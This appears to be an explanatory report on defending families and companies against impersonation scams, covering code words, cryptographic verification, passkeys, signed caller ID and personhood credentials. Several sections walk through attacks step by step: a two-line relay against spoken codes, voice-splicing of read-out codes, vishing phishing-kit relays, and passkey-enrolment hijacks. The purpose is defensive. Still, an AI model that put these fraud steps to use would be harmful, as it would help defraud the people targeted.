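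Clock drift is the easiest problem to deal with. M'Raihi and colleagues calculate that a server that also accepts the two previous codes can tolerate a clock up to 89 seconds slow. A family can also accept recent codes, but an overheard code then stays useful for longer. M'Raihi and colleagues also forbid servers from accepting the same code twice. Relatives on separate phones have no shared record of used codes, so a quick eavesdropper could try an overheard code on another relative.

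Another difficulty is that Eden's scheme asks people to read out a code from the same app that may hold their bank codes. The FBI (2025) tells people never to send anyone a two-factor code by email, text or messaging app, because swindlers use such codes to take over accounts. That advice is about account codes, so the scheme does not strictly conflict with it, but a parent who is used to reading out the family code may read out a bank code by mistake. Labelling the family code clearly, or keeping it in a separate app, would reduce that risk.

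### The relay attack on two telephone lines

Reading out half the code each does not prevent a relay attack, as Eden acknowledges. With the code 287082, two swindlers could proceed as follows:

1. One rings the mother, posing as her daughter. The other rings the daughter, posing as her mother.
2. The mother asks for the first three digits. The first swindler says that he is opening the app.
3. The second swindler asks the daughter for the first three digits, and she reads out 287.
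4. The first swindler repeats 287 to the mother, then asks her for the last three. She reads out 082.
5. When the daughter asks her supposed mother for the last three digits, the second swindler says 082.

Both women have followed Eden's instructions exactly. If the code changes partway through, the swindlers can start again with the next one.

Eden lets whoever wants to check the other person ask first. This version of the attack would not work if only the person who received the call could ask first, and revealed nothing until the caller had given the first half. Both women would be waiting to hear 287, and neither swindler could supply it. But this stricter rule fails if the swindlers persuade the daughter to make the call herself, for instance with a message about her mother's "new number". She would give the first half, and a swindler could ring her mother with it at once, so the family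 still has to dial numbers it already has.

A relay is far harder for swindlers to carry out than an ordinary scam call, because they need both relatives on the line at the same time and a convincing imitation of each.

### One key for the family or one for each pair

M'Raihi and colleagues require a different key for each person or device that proves its identity, and a single family key breaks that rule. Eden suggests giving each individual a separate code to stop a brother from posing as his sister. This doesn't work if everyone can check everyone else's code, because the brother's phone needs his sister's key to check her code and can use the same key to produce it.

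Giving each pair its own key solves the problem. The sister and mother share a key that the brother does not have. A family of n people needs n(n − 1) ÷ 2 keys, which is 15 for six people.

| | One family key | One key per person | One key per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys in a family of six | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| Keys on each phone | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Can a brother pose as his sister to their mother? | Yes | Yes | No |
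| Pairs that one stolen phone exposes | 15 | 15 | 5 |

With pairwise keys, a thief who steals one phone can impersonate its owner to the other five people, or any of those five to the owner, but the remaining ten pairs are safe. The family then replaces five keys, whereas with a single shared key everyone has to gather and scan a new one. But setting up 15 keys is tedious, and each person has to pick the right entry out of five during a worrying call. One key is probably better for most families, whose main concern is strangers. Pairwise keys make more sense for a company's finance staff, or for a family that has reason to distrust one of its members, though neither arrangement stops a relay.

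### Comparing secrets without saying them

Two phones can check whether their owners know the same word without either phone sending it. Sending a digest of the word, a scrambled value that nobody can directly reverse, would not keep the word secret, because an eavesdropper could compute the digests of all 7,776 words on the list in a fraction of a second and look for a match. Cryptographers call this an offline dictionary attack, because the attacker can make every guess on his own machine without contacting the victim again.

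Password-authenticated key exchange (PAKE) prevents it. *CPace, a balanced composable PAKE* (Abdalla, Haase and Hesse, 2026) specifies a recent version in which each phone sends only one message. Each phone uses the word to choose a starting number, then does a calculation with that number and its own fresh random secret. As a toy example, suppose "heron" gives the starting number 4, "otter" gives 9, and the phones divide every result by 23 and keep the remainder.

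- The mother's phone picks the secret 3 and sends 4³ = 64, which leaves 18.
- The daughter's phone picks the secret 5 and sends 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12.
- The mother's phone raises 12 to the power of 3 and gets 3. The daughter's phone raises 18 to the power of 5 and also gets 3. Both phones now have the same key.
- An impostor who guesses "otter" and picks the secret 5 sends 9⁵ = 59,049, which leaves 8. The mother's phone turns this into 6, whereas the impostor, working from her 18, gets 3. The keys do not match.

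An eavesdropper who sees 18 cannot tell which word produced it. It could equally have come from "heron" with the secret 3 or "otter" with the secret 10, because 9¹⁰ also leaves 18. Real systems use points on an elliptic curve and secrets from a range too large for anyone to search. Abdalla and colleagues conclude that an attacker gets at most one guess per live exchange he takes part in.

Magic Wormhole, a free program for sending files, shows that such short secrets are practical. The sender reads out a single-use code such as "7-crossover-clockwork", whose two words carry 16 bits, and the recipient types it in. An attacker who intercepts the connection has a 1 in 65,536 chance of guessing the words, and a wrong guess produces an error that the users can see. Because every transfer has a new code, an attacker would need about 45,000 attempts to have an even chance of success. Magic Wormhole's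 *Known Vulnerabilities* gives the number as about 32,000, which would be right for repeated guesses at one fixed code. If a family kept one random word from EFF's list, the number would be 3,888, and anyone would notice the failed attempts long before then.

Alexander and Goldberg applied a related method to Off-the-Record messaging, a system for encrypting online chats. The method solves the socialist millionaires' problem, in which two millionaires want to know whether they are equally rich without revealing how much they have. Here x is the mother's word and y is the daughter's, both converted to numbers, and g is a public starting number. All the arithmetic again keeps only remainders.

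1. The phones jointly create two more starting numbers, h and k. For k, the mother's phone contributes a secret exponent m and the daughter's a secret exponent n, so that k = gᵐⁿ. They create h in the same way from two other secrets.
2. The mother's phone picks a random r and sends P = kʳ and Q = gʳhˣ. The daughter's phone picks a random s and sends P′ = kˢ and Q′ = gˢhʸ. The random exponents hide the words.
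3. Each phone helps to raise Q ÷ Q′ to the power mn, using its own half of that exponent. The result is (P ÷ P′) × h raised to the power mn(x − y).
4. If the words are the same, x − y is 0, the last factor is 1, and the result equals P ÷ P′. If they differ, the result is a random-looking number that reveals nothing about either word.

With each message, the phone also sends a short mathematical proof that it followed the rules. The whole comparison took about 2.4 seconds of computing on a 2007 machine.

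The same method defeats a relay. The phones compare a digest of the word, the session and the public keys that each side sees. An attacker in the middle has to present his own key to each woman, so their phones compute different digests and the check fails even though both typed "heron". Goldberg (2013), in *How is OTR messaging with Socialist Millionaire Protocol (SMP) protected*, explained that the middleman still lacks the secret the two people share, which could be random numbers they wrote on napkins in a bar.

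Key exchange with CPace needs a similar precaution: the phones should encrypt the conversation with the resulting key. An attacker who forwards both messages unchanged does not learn the key, so he cannot join the encrypted conversation. But if an app only displayed "match" during an ordinary phone call, two attackers could relay the messages and go on talking.

Secret comparison also makes memory questions safer. The mother can send the hint "the film we watched last week", and both type the title into their phones without revealing it to each other. Alexander and Goldberg recommend that each side choose a question, because an impostor who chose the only question could pick one whose answer he had already researched. Alexander and Goldberg had not yet tested the design on users.

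These protocols require both people to have compatible software, so a daughter on a borrowed phone has to say the word itself. An attacker who already knows the word, for example from an old text message, will pass the check whichever protocol is used.

### Duress words

A correct answer shows that the speaker knows the secret, but not that she is acting freely. If someone reads out the code under threat, Eden writes, "You have verified the person but not their actions."

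As a partial remedy, the family can agree on a duress word, a second word that means "someone is forcing me". If "heron" is the normal answer, a daughter with a kidnapper beside her might say "kestrel". Her mother would carry on as if the check had succeeded and call the police on another phone. The kidnapper cannot tell from the answer alone which word he has heard, even if he knows about duress words.

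The arrangement has drawbacks. The family has to remember a second word that it will probably never use, and someone who confuses the two will cause a false alarm or, worse, signal that all is well when it isn't. The duress word also has to sound like an ordinary answer, which is harder with a rotating code. A daughter could deliberately misread a digit, but her mother might take that for an impostor's bad guess and hang up. A phrase spoken before the digits would be clearer.

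The absence of a duress word does little to show that the daughter is safe. She may be too frightened to use it, or the kidnapper may have forced her to reveal both words beforehand. A duress word also does not help when she does not know that anything is wrong. If a swindler has persuaded her that her bank account is in danger, she may sincerely ask her mother for money and give the right word.

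## The case for keys held by devices: signed messages and verified calls

People forget code words or say them too early, and swindlers can talk them into reading out a rotating code. Supporters of device-held keys want a device to keep the secret instead. A phone can hold a private key that its owner has never seen and so cannot give away in a panic. It can also check a signature hundreds of digits long in a fraction of a second.

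Signatures also need fewer secrets. A family of six needs six private keys, one on each phone, instead of 15 pairwise keys. Each phone also stores the public keys of the other five. A brother can use his sister's public key to check her signatures but not to make them.

### Signing a fresh challenge

Suppose that a mother's phone and her daughter's have already stored each other's public keys. When the daughter calls over the internet, the phones can authenticate each other before either woman speaks:

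1. The phones set up an encrypted connection. Each computes an identifier for it from fresh random values that both sides supplied.
2. The mother's phone sends a random challenge.
3. The daughter's phone combines the challenge with the connection's identifier, signs a digest of the two and returns the signature.
4. The mother's phone computes the same digest from its own copies and checks the signature with the daughter's public key.
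5. The phones then swap roles.

The challenge prevents replay, while the identifier prevents a relay. This example uses the toy RSA key from earlier, with public key (3, 33) and private key 7. The challenge is 7, the identifier is 10, and the phones add the two numbers instead of computing a proper digest.

- The daughter's phone signs 17. It raises 17 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 8.
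- The mother's phone cubes 8 to get 512, which leaves 17. That equals 7 + 10, so it accepts.
- In a relay, the swindler has one connection to the mother, with the identifier 10, and another to the daughter, with the identifier 20. He passes on the challenge 7, and the daughter's phone signs 27, which gives 3. The mother's phone cubes 3, gets 27 instead of 17, and rejects the call.

Addition would be too weak in practice. The swindler could send the daughter's phone the challenge 30 instead of 7, because 30 + 20 also leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. With a proper digest, nobody can feasibly find such a substitute.

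When someone sends a text message, the recipient's phone may be off and unable to supply a challenge. The sender's phone can instead sign the text together with the recipient's name and a serial number, and the recipient's phone can reject any serial number it has seen before. Software agents can sign their requests to websites in much the same way.

### Learning whose key it is

A valid signature shows only that the other phone holds the private key matching a stored public key. If an attacker gets his own public key stored under the daughter's name, he will pass every later check.

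Phones fetch these keys from directories run by messaging services. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) describes how an attacker who took over the directory of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, could give the mother his own key in place of her daughter's. He could then decrypt her messages, read or change them, and encrypt them again for the daughter without either woman noticing. Yen considers the attack very unlikely, since it would take a malicious insider or a break-in at a major cloud provider.

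The oldest defence is to compare keys directly. Each phone displays a safety number computed from both people's public keys, and the numbers differ if someone has substituted a key. People who meet can scan a QR code instead, but those who can't must compare the numbers over another channel they trust. WhatsApp's code has 60 digits, and its owner, Meta (2023), admits that checking it is cumbersome.

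The comparison also goes out of date. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* points out that every new device makes a new key, so people who check by hand would have to check again in every conversation. Apple solves this with a signing key for the whole account, which the owner's devices share and use to sign their individual keys. Once two people have compared account keys, they don't need to do it again when one of them adds a device.

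Public key logs automate most of this work. The service records every new key in a log that it can add to but not secretly edit. In Signal's version, as Yen explains it, three kinds of check work together:

- Outside auditors confirm that each addition leaves the earlier records intact, and they sign each version of the log only once. The service therefore cannot show the mother one log and the daughter another.
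- The daughter's phone regularly looks up her own entry, and would find any key that she had not created.
- The mother's phone looks up the daughter's entry, and does so again later, because an attacker could insert a false key and then put the real one back.

To find an entry, a phone starts in the middle of the log, works out which half holds the entry, and repeats the process on that half, so it examines at most 30 pages out of a billion. The daughter's phone checks the same pages in the same order as her mother's.

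A log exposes a swapped key but does not prevent the swap. Phones check the log only from time to time, so an attacker might read messages for a while before the swap is discovered. A daughter who finds a false entry has to warn her mother some other way, because the mother's phone cannot determine whether the key changed because of an attack or because her daughter got a new phone, which is by far the more common reason.

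### Key checks in messaging apps in 2026

Most large messaging services now offer some form of automatic check. WhatsApp and Apple announced key logs in 2023, and Meta extended WhatsApp's system to Messenger in 2025 (*Key transparency comes to Messenger*). Signal followed on 11 August 2026.

| Service | How people can compare keys | What phones check against | Outside auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
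| WhatsApp | QR code or 60-digit code | Key log, announced 2023 | Cloudflare |
| iMessage | Short code | Key log, announced 2023 | None at launch |
| Messenger | By hand | Key log, added 2025 | Cloudflare |
| Signal | QR code or safety number | Key log, added 2026 | Cloudflare, Trail of Bits |
| Google Messages | QR code | Keys saved on the phone | None |

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, checks that WhatsApp has built its directory correctly and consistently over time. Trail of Bits (2026), a security firm, wrote an auditing program for Signal from scratch. Trail of Bits counts three auditors of Signal's log, although Yen names only two. Apple started with an internal auditor because its log was taking in more than two billion entries a week, about as many as the largest comparable logs for websites had gathered in four years. Apple also has users' devices check the log and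 compare digests of the log in a small share of their messages.

All these checks have gaps. Signal's works only if the user has the contact's phone number and taps a button to start it. An iPhone reports a failed check on a contact only if both people have turned the feature on. With Google's *Android System Key Verifier*, two people scan each other's codes, and the verified mark lapses when either gets a new phone or SIM card. Google lets any encrypted messaging app use the service, but an Android user cannot yet verify a contact who has an iPhone.

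These features also address a different threat from the one in the Martinez call. Apple's *Use Contact Key Verification on Mac* says the feature is for detecting sophisticated attacks on Apple's servers, not for preventing scams, and the man who rang Del Mastro did not need to attack a server. A verified key can still help a family. Signal and WhatsApp set up calls through their encrypted messages, so one check covers both messages and calls. A swindler can imitate a daughter's voice and copy her name and photograph onto a new account, but he cannot call from the account her mother has verified unless he takes it over. A mother who receives a frightening call can ring that account to check.

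### Codes read aloud during encrypted calls

Encrypted calling systems known as crypto phones took another approach, which needs no directory or stored keys. The phones agree on a fresh key at the start of each call, and each displays a short code computed from the exchange. One person reads their code aloud, and the other checks that it matches the code on their own screen. An attacker in the middle has to agree on a separate key with each phone, so the two codes will almost certainly differ.

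The code can be short because the attacker gets only one try. Each phone commits to its random value before it receives the other's, so the attacker cannot try millions of values to find a match. With a 20-bit code, the chance of a match is about one in a million.

The method assumes that nobody can imitate the speaker's voice. Shirvanian and Saxena (2014), in *Wiretapping via Mimicry*, tested that assumption with the tools of the time. Suppose the daughter's phone displays 39715 and her mother's displays 24641. When the daughter reads out her code, the attacker replaces those few seconds with "24641" in her voice and passes on the rest unchanged. Questions about shared memories cannot expose him, because the mother really is talking to her daughter.

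Shirvanian and Saxena made the false codes either by rearranging digits or words the victim had spoken in earlier calls, or by converting another person's voice into the victim's using less than three minutes of recorded speech. Thirty volunteers listened to three sentences from a speaker and then judged whether the same person was reading a code. They accepted rearranged codes about 78% of the time, converted codes about 51% and a completely different voice about 18%.

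The listeners also accepted only 55% of the genuine codes, which had different background noise. That is close to guessing, and they accepted the rearranged recordings more often. Most of the listeners were not native speakers of English, and none knew that the test was about security, so people on a sensitive call might do better. But they might do worse if distracted, since the volunteers had nothing to do except listen. Seeing the speaker did not help much either. When the researchers replaced the spoken code in a video, only two people noticed that the lips did not match.

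The researchers' SPIES Lab later found that automatic speaker recognition also failed to detect the false codes, and that shorter codes were easier to fake. In *CCCP*, Shirvanian and Saxena (2017) proposed software that transcribes the spoken code and compares it automatically. This prevents careless comparisons and makes longer codes practical, but someone still has to recognise the voice.

*VOICE-ZEUS* (Alatawi and Saxena, 2023) shows that longer codes can even help the attacker. In an encrypted Zoom meeting, the host can read out a 40-digit code for the others to compare. An attacker who attends one meeting can record the digits, rearrange them to match the code of a meeting he sets up later, and pose as the earlier host. He then blames technical trouble and continues by chat and shared slides. Alatawi and Saxena assume that one reading contains all ten digits. A random 40-digit code does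 so about 86% of the time, so an attacker may occasionally need a second recording.

Neither attack required modern voice cloning, which can speak any code in a person's voice on demand. Reading a code aloud is therefore weak evidence unless the two people have another reason to trust the voice. They can avoid the problem by comparing keys once in person and having their phones remember them.

### Why passkeys resist a relay

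The strongest evidence for device-held keys comes from attacks on company accounts. *How 1-Time Passcodes Became a Corporate Liability* (Krebs, 2022) describes text messages that led employees to copies of their employers' sign-in pages. A program immediately forwarded each password and one-time code to the attackers, who used both on the real site before the code expired.

By 2026 criminals were renting out software that combines this relay with a telephone call. Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026) sets out the usual sequence:

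1. The attacker learns employees' names, the applications they use and the telephone number of the company's support desk.
2. He rings an employee, with the support desk's number on display, and gives a reason to visit a sign-in page that he controls.
3. The employee types a user name and password, which the attacker enters on the real page.
4. The real page asks for a second proof. The attacker switches the employee's browser to a matching page and explains over the phone what to do next.
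5. The employee types in the code or approves the request, and the attacker is in.

Some companies try to prevent careless approvals with number matching, in which the real page displays a number that the employee must enter on their phone. Okta found that this does not stop the attack, because the caller tells the employee which number to enter.

A passkey is a key pair that a device makes for one website. The private key stays on the device or in the owner's password manager, and the website stores the public key. To sign someone in, the site sends a random challenge. The browser creates a record containing the challenge and the address of the page that asked for it. After the owner unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face or PIN, the device signs the record, and the site checks the signature, the challenge and the address.

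Suppose a company's real sign-in page is at company.example and the attacker's copy is at company-login.example. The attacker can fetch a genuine challenge from the real site and pass it on, but the employee's browser finds no passkey for company-login.example. Even if the device signed the challenge, the signature would cover the wrong address, and changing the address would make the signature invalid. A six-digit code contains no address, so it works for whoever types it first. The caller also cannot talk the employee into reading out the passkey, because the employee does not know it.

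Okta, which sells a sign-in product of this kind called FastPass, reports that FastPass stopped every account takeover it saw attempted through VoidProxy, a relay service that steals passwords, codes and the cookies that keep a user signed in. Okta has an interest in the comparison, but the attackers' own behaviour supports its claim. Winterford (2025), in *Threat actors*, quotes a message from criminals posing as a chief executive: "Please sign in normally, do not use the Okta FastPass feature." A passkey offers little protection if the account still accepts a password and a code.

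The attacks continued through the autumn of 2026. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Hackers Stream Real Google Login Pages to Steal Passwords and 2FA Codes* on a service that relays live Google sign-ins. Unit 42's *Dialing for Data* (2026) describes phone phishing and extortion campaigns against healthcare and finance. According to Okta, one group poses as the IT help desk and tells employees that they urgently need to reset their passwords. Markovic (2026) reports in *ShinyHunters-linked crew resurfaces on new leak site* that the group had supplied victims to the leak site of the extortion gang ShinyHunters, and that it probably moved to a new site called Inception after the old one went offline in September. CyberSec24's *Vishing Gang Uses Fake Login Pages to Steal MFA Codes* (2026) dates the first data on Inception to 16 November and notes that passkeys can stop the group's software.

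### Attacks on passkey enrolment

Since passkeys are hard to relay, some attackers register one of their own on the victim's account. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) describes a group that has been phoning employees since April to tell them they need a new passkey for their Microsoft account. The story is plausible because in May Microsoft began letting companies prompt their staff to set up passkeys.

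The attacker first relays the employee's password and code to get into the account. The fake site then asks the employee to save a "recovery key" made of random words and to confirm the last word. The words do nothing, and this step is probably meant to keep the employee busy while the attacker adds his own passkey to the real account. Microsoft then emails the employee that a new passkey has been registered. NIST recommends this kind of notice as a safeguard, but here the genuine warning looks like confirmation that everything went well.

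By July Okta had not seen this group take over a Microsoft account directly, but in September Microsoft reported that passkey-themed attacks had compromised cloud accounts and led to data theft, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data* (2026). *New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets* (Townsend, 2026) describes a phishing kit that lets attackers get in even after the victim has changed the password and signed out every device. The victim also has to find and delete the attacker's passkey.

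This is the hijack Sakimura warned about, in which a thief uses a weak credential to add a strong one without breaking the signature scheme. A company can prevent this by requiring an existing passkey or a company-managed device before anyone adds a new passkey, though it then needs a safe way to help employees who have lost theirs.

### Signed caller ID

Ordinary telephone calls have no passkeys, and callers can often make a false number appear on the screen. American regulators have required phone companies to adopt a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the caller's phone company signs a record of the calling number, the number dialled and the time. The recipient's phone company checks the signature. The record also contains one of three attestation levels:

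- A, or full: the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number.
- B, or partial: the company knows the customer but not whether the customer may use the number.
- C, or gateway: the company is only passing on a call from another network and cannot vouch for the caller.

Even an A does not identify the speaker. The call to Del Mastro could have received one if the man used his own phone and number. The system helps against someone who falsely displays the daughter's number, because an honest phone company would not give that call an A.

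Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *CallShield*, give several reasons why false numbers persist. The system relies on certificates centred on the United States, works only on internet-based telephone networks, and often loses the signature when a call crosses an older one. Few people who receive calls know what the levels mean. The paper also cites figures that put robocalls at 25% of calls with a B and 33% of those with a C. Rabhi and colleagues are promoting an alternative, but the support-desk numbers that Okta's attackers displayed in 2026 show that false numbers are still a problem.

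Their alternative sends the check through the call's audio, so it needs neither the internet nor the phone companies' help. The two phones share a key their owners set up beforehand. During the call, the recipient's phone sends a fresh challenge, and the caller's phone answers with a value computed from the challenge and the key. The phones hide these messages in the speech as a faint signal carrying 25 bits per second. A typical modern signature of 512 bits would take more than 20 seconds to send at that rate, which may be why Rabhi and colleagues chose shared keys.

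In their tests, CallShield authenticated 99.2% of genuine callers on clear lines and over 95% under common kinds of distortion, and it accepted no attacker who lacked the key. The whole process took 63 seconds on average, which is a long time to listen to someone crying without knowing whether the call is genuine. The tests did not cover attackers who take over a call in progress.

Some banks and cryptocurrency exchanges are trying a simpler check, according to Okta. When a caller claims to be from the company, the customer signs in to its mobile app, which shows whether a member of staff is on the phone with them. The customer does not have to judge a voice or read out a code. The check covers only that company, so it does not help if the caller claims to be a police officer.

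### Stolen phones, hijacked accounts and borrowed phones

A device-held key authenticates a device, which someone other than its owner may be using. A thief who can unlock the daughter's phone can send messages and make calls with her real keys, and every check on her mother's phone will succeed. Requiring a fingerprint before each call would make this harder for a thief, but not for a kidnapper who has the daughter with him.

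An attacker can also hijack an account without touching the phone. In a SIM swap, he persuades a phone company to move the daughter's number to his SIM card, and may then be able to register her messaging account on his phone. His phone makes new keys, and the log correctly records them as the current keys for her number. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* warns that the check does not verify anyone's real-world identity or prevent someone from taking over an account.

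The mother may get a warning that her daughter's key has changed, but she would get the same warning if her daughter had bought a new phone. Most warnings will therefore have harmless causes, and she may learn to ignore them. The warning becomes useful again if the family responds to every change by meeting or asking for the safe word.

A private key on the daughter's phone doesn't help if she loses the phone abroad and rings from a stranger's, though she can still give the safe word, "heron". Signed caller ID can confirm only that the stranger is allowed to use the stranger's number. If she signs in to her own account on the borrowed phone, she has to trust its owner, and she might need a code sent to the phone she lost.

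## The case for personhood credentials

Code words and stored keys work between people who already know each other. An online forum's operator deals mostly with strangers and may have no reason to ask their names, but needs to know whether 1,000 accounts belong to 1,000 people or to one person running AI software.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personhood credentials* that AI has made it much harder to tell whether an account belongs to a real person. AI software can write, appear on video and use websites much as a person does. It is also cheap, so someone who once had to pay workers to play hundreds of invented people can use software instead. Even crude bots did damage in 2017, when they sent nearly 18 million comments to the US Federal Communications Commission during its consultation on net neutrality.

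The usual defences all have weaknesses:

- CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, no longer do so reliably. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, cites a program that passes every challenge of one common type in no more attempts than a person needs.
- Fees shut out poorer users but do not deter anyone whose fraud earns more than the fee.
- Anyone can obtain phone numbers and email addresses in bulk.
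- Identity checks reveal far more than whether a user is real, and AI can fake the photographs.
- Tools that detect AI-generated content miss fake accounts that only repost or "like" what real people wrote, however accurate the tools become.

Adler and colleagues base their proposal on two things that AI cannot do: pass as a person face to face, and forge strong digital signatures. Each person proves once, with evidence from the physical world, that they are real. An issuer then gives them a credential to use online without giving a name. The system has to meet two requirements:

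- Credential limit: each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and uses expiry dates or repeated checks to make theft and transfer less useful.
- Unlinkable pseudonyms: the holder has a different pseudonym at each service. Nobody can connect the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

The limit on credentials per person stops anyone from opening unlimited accounts, and unlinkable pseudonyms prevent the credential from being used to track everything its holder does online. Adler and colleagues worry that without personhood credentials, services overwhelmed by fake accounts will demand everyone's legal identity.

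### How one secret produces many pseudonyms

Designers can build such a system in several ways. In one common design, the issuer signs a secret number without seeing it. Suppose that a woman called Nadia wants to join a forum and a marketplace:

1. Nadia shows the issuer her passport. Her phone picks a secret number, disguises it and sends the disguised version. The issuer checks that nobody has used this passport before and signs what it received. The phone removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the secret. Cryptographers call this a blind signature.
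2. When Nadia joins the forum, her phone puts the secret and the forum's name through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The result is her pseudonym there, also called a nullifier.
3. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the other side that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement is that Nadia's phone knows a secret signed by the issuer, and that the pseudonym comes from that secret and the forum's name.
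4. The forum's software checks the proof with the issuer's public key, and checks that no existing account has the same pseudonym.

In a toy example of a blind signature, the issuer uses the RSA key from earlier, with public key (3, 33) and private key 7.

- Nadia's phone picks the secret 5 and the disguise 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7.
- The issuer raises 7 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 28.
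- The phone divides 28 by 2 to get 14. This is a valid signature on 5, because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves 5 when divided by 33.

The issuer has seen neither 5 nor 14. It cannot work them out from the 7, because 7 could equally be the secret 13 disguised with 4.

To make a pseudonym, the phone takes a number that stands for the service, raises it to the power of the secret, divides the result by 23 and keeps the remainder. If the forum's number is 3, Nadia's pseudonym there is 13, because 3⁵ is 243, which leaves a remainder of 13. If the marketplace's number is 8, her pseudonym there is 16, because 8⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 16.

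Her phone can then prove that it knows the secret behind 13 without revealing it:

- It picks a random number, 4, and sends 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12.
- The forum's software replies with a random challenge, 2.
- The phone computes 4 + 2 × 5 = 14. It sends 3 instead, because remainders of powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps.
- The software checks that 3³ leaves the same remainder as 12 × 13². Both leave 4, so it accepts.

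The random number, 4, hides the secret in the phone's answer. An impostor without the secret can pass only by guessing the challenge beforehand. A complete proof also shows that the issuer signed the same secret, without revealing the secret or the signature.

Real systems use far larger numbers and require signed secrets to have a special format. Without that format, a forger could choose a signature first and then compute the secret that matches it. With the toy key, he could pick the signature 2, cube it to get 8, and claim that the issuer had signed 8.

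| | What they see | What they cannot work out |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Nadia's passport and the number 7 | Her secret, her pseudonyms and where she uses them |
| Forum | The pseudonym 13 and a valid proof | Her name, and that she is 16 at the marketplace |
| Marketplace | The pseudonym 16 and a valid proof | Her name, and that she is 13 at the forum |

If Nadia tries to open a second account at the forum, her phone again produces 13, and the software finds that 13 already has an account. She cannot switch to another secret, because the issuer will not sign a second one for the same passport. If the moderators ban 13, she cannot rejoin with that credential, though she can still use the marketplace. A forum that allows each person three accounts can ask for separate pseudonyms for "forum 1", "forum 2" and "forum 3".

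Adler and colleagues sketch a slightly different design, in which the issuer keeps a list of public keys and lets each person add one. The holder proves they have the private key for some entry on the list, without revealing which. Neither design hides Nadia's network address or her browser's characteristics, which websites already use to track people.

### Establishing that a person has enrolled only once

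Cryptography can limit Nadia to one pseudonym per credential at each service, but the issuer has to make sure she gets only one credential. The issuer can rely on documents, biometrics or other people who vouch for her.

Documents are the most familiar method. Many passports contain a chip with digitally signed data, so even a private issuer can check that the passport is genuine. But about 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, and someone with two nationalities may have two passports.

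Nearly everyone has irises or fingerprints, but an issuer that relies on them has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. NIST allows a false match rate of at most one in 10,000 when a system compares a person with a single stored record. With 18 million people enrolled, that rate would produce about 1,800 false matches for every newcomer. To turn away fewer than one honest newcomer in 100, the issuer would need a rate below about one in 1.8 billion. Users also have to trust that the scanner has no hidden functions and that the issuer does not enroll people who don't exist.

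With vouching, existing members confirm that a newcomer is a real person. This requires no documents or scans, but someone with several separate circles of friends may collect a credential from each. It can also exclude people who know few members. *Personhood Credentials* (Ide and Sharma, 2025) reviews existing systems and quotes a user of one, BrightID, who found it hard to connect with enough people.

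Another system, Idena, had everyone solve puzzles at the same time, so that nobody could easily solve two sets. That works only as long as software cannot solve the puzzles.

### World and the European identity wallets

The largest system built for this purpose is World, formerly Worldcoin, which scans irises with a device called the Orb. World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and now counts about 18 million verified people, according to Porcelli, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population. Tools for Humanity, the company that led its development, was co-founded by Sam Altman, who also co-founded OpenAI. The 2024 proposal, some of whose lead authors worked at OpenAI, states that it does not endorse World or any other system.

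| System | How it checks uniqueness | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| World | Iris scan | About 18 million people, 2026 |
| Proof of Humanity | Vouching, with a public video | About 17,000 people, 2022 |
| Idena | Puzzles solved at the same time | Several thousand people, 2022 |
| EU identity wallets | Government records | Three of 27 countries, September 2026 |

In October 2026 World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries. The app handles three types of proof, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that people still have to visit an Orb to get the one that shows they are human. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes new World tools that combine proof-of-human credentials with checks that a live person is present. Regulators in several countries have investigated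 or restricted World's data collection.

European identity wallets could eventually reach far more people. EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a free wallet app containing a signed identity record, and nobody may have more than one such record per country. According to a European Commission paper, having this record would be enough to show that a user is human.

The deadline for the wallets is 24 December 2026, but only three countries had launched one by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted a Latvian official as saying that practically no country would meet the deadline.

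Even on time, the wallets would not yet be personhood credentials. Porcelli identifies several obstacles:

- Websites that receive the ordinary signed record can recognise it and link its holder's visits.
- Each website has to register with the authorities before it may ask a wallet for anything.
- A phone can produce a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid record in under a second, but the EU's reference app does not have this feature switched on.
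- Wallets must create a separate pseudonym for each website on request, but users can delete one and get another. A website therefore cannot use them to limit accounts.

Porcelli, an independent researcher, proposes a way around most of these problems. A single registered issuer would check the wallet and blind-sign a fixed number of tokens, and the user's browser would use one token per session at each website. The websites would not need to register or learn anything about the user. But the issuer would count tokens against the wallet's pseudonym, so a user who deleted the pseudonym could get a new set. The scheme will therefore limit accounts per person only when wallets limit pseudonyms.

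Digital rights groups have a more basic objection. They warn that the privacy safeguards are not ready and that the wallets could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

### What potential users feared and wanted

In October 2024, Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people about personhood credentials, in what they describe as the first user study of the idea. Ten participants lived in the United States, 12 in Europe and one in New Zealand. Each watched an explanatory video and discussed six uses: banking, healthcare, social media, AI chatbots, government services and employment checks. Participants then sketched their own designs and answered a short survey.

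Participants saw benefits in places where bots already bothered them. One earned money from online surveys and suspected that bots were taking spots she could have filled. Another was tired of meeting bots in shooting games.

Many nevertheless feared that issuers would gain too much power, that criminals would fake credentials, and that a credential would reveal more than it was supposed to. One woman had heard that World kept a code made from each person's iris. She preferred email because she at least knew what information the company would hold. She also thought travelling to an Orb for a scan was impractical.

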